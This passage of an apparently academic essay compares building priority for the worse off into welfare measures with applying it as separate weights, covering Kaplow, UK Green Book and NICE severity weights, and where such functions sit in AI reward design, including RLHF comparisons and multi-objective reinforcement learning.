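| Utilitarian, η = 0.5 | 0.25 | £5,900 |
| Utilitarian with the steeper income curve, η = 0.75 | 0.25 | £13,600 |
| Prioritarian, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | £28,400 |

Building priority into the income curve therefore differs from building it into the measure of welfare. Under the rewritten measure, w* = √w, the disabled person gets half as much welfare as other people from the same income, because the square root of a quarter is a half. A utilitarian who adds up w* agrees with the prioritarian about the £100,000. The steeper income curve gives the same results as w* only for people who turn income into welfare equally well.

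Stronger priority widens the gap. With −1/w, a pound counts four times as much if it goes to the disabled person, even though it benefits them less. Parfit thought prioritarians could make this claim about people whose mental illness limits how much they benefit from resources. A utilitarian who multiplies an income curve by 0.25 can't make this claim, however steep the curve is.

### Kaplow on concave utility and concave welfare

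*Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income* (Kaplow 2010) shows that the two sources of curvature are not interchangeable, though economists who study taxation often treated them as if they were. Kaplow calls each person's w their "utility" and uses "welfare" for the social value that the priority function assigns to it. The curvature of the income curve is added to the total directly, while the curvature of the priority function is first multiplied by the percentage by which w rises when income rises by 1 per cent. For the power curve that percentage is 1 − η, which gives the formula above in the form η + (1 − η)γ.

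His example uses logarithms for both curves. One person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, so an extra dollar adds ten times as much to the poorer person's welfare. Their welfare levels, 9.2 and 11.5, are so close that the priority function multiplies that ratio by only 1.25. The poorer person's extra dollar therefore counts 12.5 times as much, compared with 10 times for a utilitarian. If most people are in this position, the argument between utilitarians and moderate prioritarians makes little difference to tax policy.

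Kaplow immediately points out a problem with this conclusion. The logarithm of an income depends on the unit in which we measure the income.

| Unit of income | Welfare of the two people | How many times as much the poorer person's dollar counts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9.2 and 11.5 | 12.5 |
| $1,000 | 2.3 and 4.6 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 0 and 2.3 | No finite number |

A change of unit raises or lowers everyone's welfare by the same amount, which moves the zero point that Atkinson curves depend on. Kaplow suggests that zero lies at an income so low that life would not be worth living, rather than wherever economists choose to put it. He also suggests that people's willingness to pay for protection against fatal risks is evidence of how far above zero they are. Priority would then matter most just above zero, so it could greatly affect benefits for the very poor but have little effect on how the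 middle class and the rich share the tax burden.

The formula also fails when η is above 1, and Kaplow thinks most economists would put it between 1 and 2. If η and γ are both 2, the total is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, as if two strong reasons to favour the poor had cancelled out. This happens because the usual income curve for η = 2 is −1/m, which makes everyone's welfare negative, and Atkinson functions don't work for negative welfare. We can fix this by adding a constant, so that w = 1 − 1/m, where m is income as a multiple of the level at which life has zero welfare. With γ = 2, the total curvature is then 4 for someone on twice that income and 2.2 for someone on eleven times it. The priority function adds to the total again, but much less for people who are further from zero.

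### Economists who changed the label

James Mirrlees's 1971 paper on income tax, a founding work of the field, applied a curved function to each person's utility. This function looks like one that gives priority to the worse off, but Mirrlees explained in a 1982 footnote that he was a utilitarian and meant it to be part of people's utility. Kaplow treats the footnote as a clarification. It is also a real case of renaming an apparent priority function as part of utility, and none of the calculated tax rates had to change.

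Anthony Atkinson was less strict in 1973, suggesting that the curvature "may reflect social values as well as individual utility". In 1976, Nicholas Stern simply preferred the social value of an extra pound to fall with the square of income, which means a total curvature of 2.

Kaplow objects that nobody can choose the total on values alone, since part of it depends on facts about people. If new evidence put η close to 0, someone who insists on a total of 2 would have to give strong priority to the worse off. If the evidence put η at 3, the same person would have to think that utilitarians do too much for the poor. It would be odd for a moral view about priority to change whenever economists revised their estimate of η. Someone with a settled view about γ would let the total change instead.

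This objection is convincing, but Kaplow's way of finding η is more controversial. He infers it from how people behave under risk, which gives the right value only if people are neutral about risks to their own welfare.

### The weights that governments use

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses in money, counting a pound the same whoever gets it. If a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, this method gives extra weight to each unit of the rich person's welfare. Distributional weights can correct for this, and they can also go further and give priority to the worse off.

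British guidance only makes the correction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3.

Both incomes are adjusted for the size and make-up of households. If a group's income is half the national median, its weight is 2.46, so a gain of £1,000 counts as £2,460. For a group on twice the median, the same gain counts as £406. Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted results. HM Treasury justifies the exponent as an estimate of the elasticity of marginal utility of income, based on international evidence. This elasticity is η, and the formula contains nothing that corresponds to γ.

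HM Treasury uses a lower elasticity to compare people at different times than it uses in its distributional weights. In *Discounting* (2026), the annual discount rate of 3.5 per cent includes 2 percentage points for the "wealth effect". People in future will probably consume more, so an extra pound will do them less good. HM Treasury calculates this effect by multiplying expected growth of 2 per cent by an elasticity of 1.0, though it also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With the 1.3 from the distributional weights, the discount rate would be 4.1 per cent. If both elasticities describe how income affects welfare, it is hard to see why they should differ.

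In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both purposes. That would reduce the weight for a group on half the median income to 2.38. They call the exponent in the distributional weights "intratemporal inequality aversion", which sounds more like a value judgement than an estimate of η. We can't tell which it is from the use of one number, because a utilitarian has reason to use the same η within and between generations, and a prioritarian has just as much reason to use the same total curvature for both.

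The treatment of health is more revealing. HM Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5 per cent, leaving out the wealth effect, because an extra year of life won't bring people less welfare as they get richer. A utilitarian can accept this reasoning. But if people in future are better off, a prioritarian thinks that an equally large benefit to them counts for less, and this applies to a year of life as much as to a pound. HM Treasury's argument works only if the wealth effect is entirely about the measure. (Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate for health and allow for changes in its value relative to other goods.)

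In the United States, the equivalent guidance is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget. A revision in November 2023 let agencies use distributional weights based on the marginal utility of income, as *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes. It set the elasticity at 1.4. The Office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, makes a qualified case for updating the circular.

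American supporters of weights also present them as a correction to the measure. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that with weights, a dollar of impact represents the same amount of welfare at any income. This helps politically because officials can defend the weights with evidence and needn't claim that anyone's welfare matters more.

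But these weights depend only on income. A disabled person on the median income gets a weight of 1, however little welfare that income brings. Group averages also leave out differences between members. Freeman and Groom show that the right weight for a group depends on which of its members benefit. If a group's median income equals the national median, the British formula gives it a weight of 1, but a scheme that helps only members on half that income should have a weight of 2.46.

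### Measuring welfare before weighting it

Adler and Norheim edited *Prioritarianism in Practice* to show how governments could separate measuring welfare from weighting it. An analyst first estimates each person's welfare from factors such as income, health and leisure, then applies a function that gives priority to the worse off. The contributors use this method to assess taxation, health policy, risk regulation, education, climate policy and the response to COVID-19. They also consider it as an alternative to GDP for judging how well a society is doing.

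Suppose that households on half the median income have 80 per cent of the welfare of median households. In the second step, a logarithmic priority function would multiply the British weight of 2.46 by 1.25, giving about 3.1. The analyst could then report separately how much of the weight came from evidence about income and how much from a moral view.

The method is attractive in practice because it gives each policy a single score, even under uncertainty, and because separability lets analysts leave out everyone the policy doesn't affect. But Adler and Norheim acknowledge that prioritarianism hasn't yet had much influence on what governments do. Some agencies give extra weight to people who are badly off when they set health policy.

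### Asking people to trade off patients

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as a fraction. Researchers can find the fraction with time trade-offs or gambles, in which respondents judge what would be better for one person. In a person trade-off, respondents compare benefits to several people, for example by judging how many patients we would have to cure of a mild condition to do as much good as curing one patient of a severe condition.

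Suppose that time trade-offs put a year with the mild condition at 0.8 and a year with the severe one at 0.4. Curing the severe condition for a year adds 0.6 and curing the mild one adds 0.2, so one severe case should be worth three mild ones. But in a person trade-off, people say it is worth five. To match this answer and keep the severe condition at 0.4, we have to move the mild one up to 0.88. Curing it then adds only 0.12, a fifth of 0.6.

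Living with the mild condition is the same as before. If people asked for five because they care more about the severely ill, the scale now includes that concern, just as w* includes a prioritarian's concern for the worse off. Nebel's attempt to measure welfare by joining lives into a population fails for prioritarians in the same way.

In 1999, Erik Nord and colleagues defended this use of person trade-offs in *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes*. They distinguished a treatment's benefit to the patient from the value society places on providing it, and wanted the numbers used to allocate resources to reflect that social value. A scale of social value is coherent as long as nobody uses it to measure how well patients' lives go.

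The difference would matter to a patient with the mild condition who is considering an operation that would either cure or kill them. If 0.8 is the right measure and we accept Bernoulli's hypothesis, the operation is worth having as long as the risk of death is below 20 per cent. If the surgeon uses 0.88, the limit falls to 12 per cent, and a patient facing a risk between the two would turn down a worthwhile operation because other people have worse illnesses.

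### Severity weights

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, keeps severity out of its measure of health. In 2022 it introduced separate severity weights, which it applies to the QALYs that a treatment adds. The weight depends on how much future health patients would lose to their condition under the care they would otherwise get, compared with other people of the same age and sex.

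| Future QALYs lost | Share of future QALYs lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 | Less than 85 per cent | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85 to 95 per cent | 1.2 |
| At least 18 | At least 95 per cent | 1.7 |

If the two columns give different weights, the higher one applies. The weights replaced a rule that favoured treatments at the end of life, and NICE set them so that they would cost the health service no more overall than that rule had. The weight of 1.7 is therefore not an estimate of anyone's priority function.

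Keeping the weight separate makes it easier to avoid counting severity twice. In the example, one severe case was worth three mild ones on the time trade-off scale. If the severe condition qualifies for a weight of 1.7 and the mild one for no extra weight, the ratio rises to 5.1, close to the five that people asked for. But if an analyst applies the same weight to the person trade-off scale, which already gives a ratio of five, the ratio becomes 8.5, well above what people asked for.

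Time trade-offs reduce this risk but may not remove it. Respondents think about a single life, so they have no other patient to favour. But if Otsuka is right that relief does people more good when their lives are going badly, the 0.6 may already include some of what makes severity seem important. An agency would need to know why people favour the severely ill before it could say how much weight to add.

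NICE's weights also can't be turned into a new measure of health, because they depend on where a patient starts. Suppose a child would have 24 future QALYs without a disease and has 5 with current care. The loss is 19, so the weight is 1.7, and a treatment that adds 8 QALYs counts as 13.6. If two successive treatments add 4 QALYs each instead, the first counts as 6.8. Once it has become standard care, the loss is only 15, so the weight falls to 1.2 and the second counts as 4.8. The total is 11.6 for the same improvement. On any measure that assigns a number to each level of health, the two steps would have to add up to the whole. A priority function meets this condition because it gives less weight to gains as the patient's position improves, whereas NICE applies the starting weight to the entire gain.

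Voorhoeve points out that the simpler rule of counting QALYs equally requires an agency to know only the average improvement in patients' health, while a prioritarian needs to know how well each patient would fare with and without the treatment. Even the average improvement is often unknown. NICE's weights also require an estimate of what typical patients lose.

Priority weights also require a decision about which part of a life counts. Adler applies priority to lifetime welfare, because a person can be compensated at one time for a loss at another. NICE looks only at future health. Suppose an 80-year-old would normally expect 6.5 more QALYs but will get 0.3, while a 30-year-old would expect 21 but will get 10. The older patient loses 95 per cent of the expected QALYs and gets a weight of 1.7. The younger one loses 11 QALYs, about half, and gets a weight of 1. If both have been healthy until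 now, the extra weight goes to the patient who has already had 50 more years of good health.

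## What the choice does to an AI system's objective

NICE measures health first and applies its severity weights afterwards. The designer of an AI system that serves several people can also keep the weights separate, or can build them into the measure. Many such systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If the system has a separate reward for each person, the designer can make each reward an estimate of that person's welfare, w, and apply g when combining the rewards, or can use g(w) as each person's reward and add the rewards together.

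The two designs rank actions the same way if every action has a single certain result that arrives all at once. But most systems act under uncertainty and over many steps, so their objectives average over possible outcomes and sum over time. The designer has to decide whether to apply g before or after each of these operations.

### Before or after averaging

Suppose a system can give one person either a sure reward of 8 or a gamble with even odds of 16 or 1, and g is the square root. If the designer applies g to the expected reward, the gamble ranks higher, because its expected reward is 8.5. If the designer instead builds g into the reward, the sure 8 ranks higher, because it scores 2.83 and the gamble scores 2.5, the average of 4 and 1.

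Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who train systems on several rewards at once, have names for these two rules. Let G be the list of everyone's total rewards over one run of the system, and let u be the function that turns the list into a single number. Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages G over possible runs and then applies u, which gives u(E[G]). Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies u to each run and then averages the results, which gives E[u(G)]. The order matters when u is non-linear (*AETDICE*, 2026). If u applies g to each person's total and adds up the results, SER is ex ante prioritarianism and ESR is ex post prioritarianism.

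Keeping g outside the reward therefore doesn't determine how a system handles risk. A designer can store plain welfare estimates and still apply g to each finished run, in which case the system will choose the sure 8.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends ESR when a user's utility comes from a single run, and SER when it comes from many. For a system that serves the public, the choice depends on whether it serves the same people repeatedly. If one person faces the gamble 1,000 times, their total will be close to 8,500, compared with 8,000 from the sure option, so even someone whose utility is the square root of their final total prefers the gambles. If 1,000 people face it once each, the average is still about 8.5, but nobody receives that amount. About half end up with 1, and the square roots of everyone's welfare add up to about 2,500, compared with 2,828 if everyone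 gets 8.

### Rewards that arrive over time

Now suppose the rewards are certain but arrive in two steps. One plan gives a person 9 and then 0, and the other gives 4 and then 4. The first plan scores higher if we take the square root of the total (3 against 2.83), but the second scores higher if we take the square root at each step and then add (4 against 3). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call the per-step rule returns of scalarised rewards and note that single-objective reinforcement learning uses it by default.

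| Where the square root goes | 16 or 1, against a sure 8 | (9, 0) against (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| On the expected total (SER) | Gamble | (9, 0) |
| On the total of each run (ESR) | Sure 8 | (9, 0) |
| On the reward at each step | Sure 8 | (4, 4) |

The per-step rule gives priority to bad moments rather than to people whose lives go badly. Its ranking of plans also depends on what the designer counts as a step. If the designer merges the two steps into one, the rewards are 9 and 8, and the first plan ranks first again.

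The per-step rule still has a practical advantage, because its rewards add up. Many learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a non-linear function of the total breaks the additivity this equation needs. Suppose the person offered 16 or 1 has already received 100. The square root of the total is then 10.39 with the sure 8 and averages 10.41 with the gamble, so the gamble is better, although the sure 8 was better for someone starting from zero. A system that uses the whole total therefore has to keep track of what each person has already received, which the per-step rule makes unnecessary.

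If each person's running total starts at zero when the system is switched on, priority goes to people who have gained little from the system, though they may be well off in every other way. On Adler's view, priority applies to lifetime welfare, so the system would need an estimate of how each person's life had gone before then.

Designers can reward an AI system at each step and still apply the weights to the whole total. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set taxes in a simulated economy, rewarding it at each step by the change in social welfare since the previous step. If social welfare is the square root of one person's running total, the plan (9, 0) earns 3 and then 0, while (4, 4) earns 2 and then 0.83. Without discounting, these rewards add up to 3 and 2.83, the same scores as before.

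Mertens and colleagues tested the three placements in a simulation of three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some random variation. If each worker stays on the task that suits their skill, the average doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8.

The researchers used S-shaped curves, under which outcomes get sharply worse around a daily dose of 25 or a monthly dose of 400. When they applied the curve to each day, the system mostly left the workers where they were. But a daily dose of 17.5, though below 25, adds up to 525 over a 30-day month, which is well above 400. When they applied the curve to each month's total, the system rotated the workers and kept all three near 400. When they applied it to the long-run average, the system protected the two more skilled workers and, in the researchers'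 word, "sacrificed" the third.

This shows that the placement can change who gets hurt, but it isn't evidence that SER neglects the worst off in general. An S-shaped curve flattens at high doses, so once a worker is far above 400, further exposure barely affects the score. A priority function instead makes each further loss count for more. The experiment was also small, with three random seeds, and it used a different learning algorithm for each rule, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

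### What comparisons reveal about welfare

These examples assume that the rewards are estimates of welfare. Companies that train chatbots often learn rewards from comparisons instead, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses and choose the one they prefer. The designer then fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing response a over response b is

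σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, people choose each response half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, they choose the better response 73 per cent of the time, and if the rewards differ by 3, they choose it 95 per cent of the time.

The unit of reward therefore measures how consistently people choose. Suppose Ann and Bob would each gain 10 units of welfare from the better of two responses. Ann reads hastily and picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, while Bob picks it 95 per cent of the time. If we fit a reward model to each person's choices, the learned gains are 1 for Ann and 3 for Bob. A system that adds up these rewards gives Bob three times as much weight as Ann, although they have the same amount at stake.

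The zero point is arbitrary as well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that adding the same number to the rewards of every response to a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The plain sum still ranks the responses the same way, because every total changes by the same amount, but the ranking by the sum of square roots depends on where zero is. If two responses give Ann and Bob learned rewards of (1, 10) and (4, 4), the sum of square roots is higher for the first response. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the rewards fit Ann's and Bob's choices equally well, but the second response now ranks higher.

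### Curving a learned reward

Wang and colleagues dealt with the arbitrary zero by choosing a reference response for each prompt. They replaced the learned reward r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. This function is increasing and concave, so improving a bad response counts for more than improving a good one. Suppose that people would prefer one response to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. Under one standard setting, training on raw rewards makes the second response ten times as likely relative to the first. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01.

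In the experiments, the transformed reward did better than the raw one however far training moved the model from its starting point. The log-sigmoid needed a separate reference for each prompt. With the same zero for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

Wang and colleagues' function has the shape of a priority function, but they used it to combine properties of a response, not the interests of different people. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The sum of the raw rewards is the same for both responses. The transformed sum is higher for the balanced response because it is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects, assuming the two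 judgements are independent.

A designer could use the same formula to combine people, with a reference response that each person finds acceptable. Each person's zero would then represent an acceptable response, not zero welfare. A wretched person and a happy one would both be at zero when they got an acceptable response, so the numbers would leave out the difference in how their lives are going, which priority for the worse off depends on.

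Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, did apply a family of welfare functions to different people. They asked small groups in the United Kingdom to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 16 candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how much each member would agree with each one. The system chose the statement with the highest value of

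W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i and n is the number of people. With α = 0 this is the average, with α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows it approaches the agreement of the most opposed member.

Bakker and colleagues assumed that predicted agreement was cardinal and comparable between people. Participants had rated statements on a seven-point scale, which might have supplied a common unit. But the researchers converted the ratings into pairs, dropped pairs that differed by one point or less, and trained the second model to predict which statement in each pair a person preferred. This treated a rating of 7 against 2 the same as 5 against 2. The resulting scores have the same problems as Ann's and Bob's, even though W needs a meaningful zero.

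People preferred the statements chosen by average agreement to those from models without this training more than 70 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by the average, the product and the minimum. None of the three kinds scored best by its own standard, as each would have if the welfare function had worked as intended. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the average had higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum. The researchers suggest that the average already helped dissenters so much that the other functions had little to add. Errors in the predicted scores could also explain the result.

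The outer exponent in W doesn't affect which of several certain outcomes ranks highest, but it matters under uncertainty. A system trained to maximise the expected value of W follows Alexandrie's rule, so with only one person it prefers the gamble between 16 and 1 to the sure 8, whatever α is. A designer who copies the formula could adopt this rule by accident.

### Comparisons that hide how much people care

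Bakker and colleagues predicted each person's agreement separately, whereas ordinary RLHF fits one reward to everyone's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes that reward as the utility of a "mythical" user. Nobody can add priority for the worse off to it afterwards, because it doesn't contain separate numbers for different people.

Gölz and colleagues asked whether training on comparisons at least leads to high average utility. They measured the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average that a method achieves. They assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), with the same β. Assuming the same β for everyone rules out the difference between Ann and Bob.

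Even so, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible responses. About 20 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from the others. The remaining 80 per cent get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. When a is compared with another response, the minority nearly always choose a, while the majority choose it about 38 per cent of the time. Overall, a wins half its comparisons, and so does every other response. The average utility is 0.20 for a and 0.08 for each alternative, but if each user makes only one comparison, the data can't be used to distinguish a from the alternatives.

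Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, achieves this bound. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

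The problem is at least as serious for a prioritarian. If we treat the numbers in the example as levels of welfare and take square roots, a scores 0.20 and each alternative scores 0.25. The utilitarian should choose a and this prioritarian should choose anything else, but neither can tell from the comparisons which response is a.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) build on this work in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using the fact that many chatbots have some information about their users and can answer them differently. They prove that one trained policy can match the distortion bound within every group the designer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, they trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. The group with the highest distortion had an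 average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means it got about 93 per cent of the welfare its own best fixed mix would have given it, instead of 78 per cent.

This protects groups from having their preferences ignored, but it doesn't give priority to the worse off. Suppose one group is at 0.2 and could do no better under any fixed mix, while another is at 0.8 and could be at 1. Their distortions are 1 and 1.25, so by this measure the system serves the better-off group worse.

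### A planner with two curves

In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues wrote the welfare of the simulated people themselves and didn't have to infer it from comparisons. Each person's utility was

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is money, L is labour and η sets how fast the benefit of money diminishes. The planner maximised either the product of equality and productivity or an average of these utilities, in which each person's weight was the inverse of their pre-tax income. Zheng and colleagues called the second objective utilitarian.

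The objective favours the poor in two ways. Someone with a tenth of another person's income gets more utility from an extra coin because of η, and each unit of that utility counts ten times as much because of the weight. But the weight isn't a priority function, because it depends on income rather than welfare. If one person earns more than another but works so hard that their utilities are equal, the planner still gives the lower earner more weight.

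The earlier *The AI Economist* (2020) used the inverse of a person's endowment as the weight. The effect of this weight depends on whether it stays fixed when the endowment changes. Suppose that η is 0.5, we ignore labour, and the weight changes with the endowment without rescaling. Someone with 4 coins has a utility of 2 and adds 2/4 = 0.5 to the total. With 9 coins, the same person has a utility of 4 but adds only 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The total falls even though someone became better off and nobody became worse off, which can't happen under utilitarianism or prioritarianism.

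Compared with the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes, the planner's taxes raised the weighted average by over 8 per cent with four simulated people and by 2 per cent with ten. They raised the product of equality and productivity by over 12 per cent with four people and by 8.6 per cent with ten. The Saez taxes always produced a higher weighted average than a version of US federal taxes, but often a lower product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that the ranking of tax schedules in this work depends on the choice of welfare function.

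A designer can't move the product of equality and productivity into people's separate rewards, since equality depends on how their incomes compare.

### What a specification has to record

Suppose an inspector finds that a system's rewards for one person added up to 4 over two days. If the designer took the square root of the person's welfare each day, that welfare could have been 4 on both days, for a total of 8, or 16 on one day and 0 on the other, for a total of 16. The inspector can't recover the original numbers from the sum, or work out what the system would have done with a milder priority function. A specification therefore needs to require the system to record each person's welfare estimate at each step, before applying g.

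The record should also explain what those estimates measure and where they came from. For rewards learned from comparisons, it should state how the designer chose the zero and why a unit for one person is supposed to equal a unit for another. If the designer assumes that everyone has the same β, the record should say so.

The record should next give the function g, with its parameters in the units of the welfare estimates, and should separately list any curve for the diminishing benefit of money or other resources. Zheng and colleagues ask anyone who uses their system to publish a model card, which describes the ethical considerations behind a trained model. They also want any policy based on such simulations to rest on code that people can inspect. Someone reading the code can see that it takes a square root, but not whether the programmer meant this as a fact about welfare or as priority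 for the worse off. Mirrlees had to explain his own formula in a footnote for the same reason.

The record must also give the order of operations, so that an inspector knows whether g applies to each step, each run or the long-run average. It must state how long the steps and runs are. Discounting, outer exponents, everyone's starting totals and weights that change with the outcome can also affect the result.

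Finally, the designer should report how the trained system behaves, because Bakker and colleagues found that changing the welfare function may have no detectable effect. Two test choices, a gamble on 16 or 1 against a sure 8 and (9, 0) against (4, 4), can distinguish the three placements of the square root. But they can't show whether the square root belongs to welfare or to priority, because calling √w "welfare" changes none of the choices. An inspector would need the evidence behind the welfare estimates to settle that.
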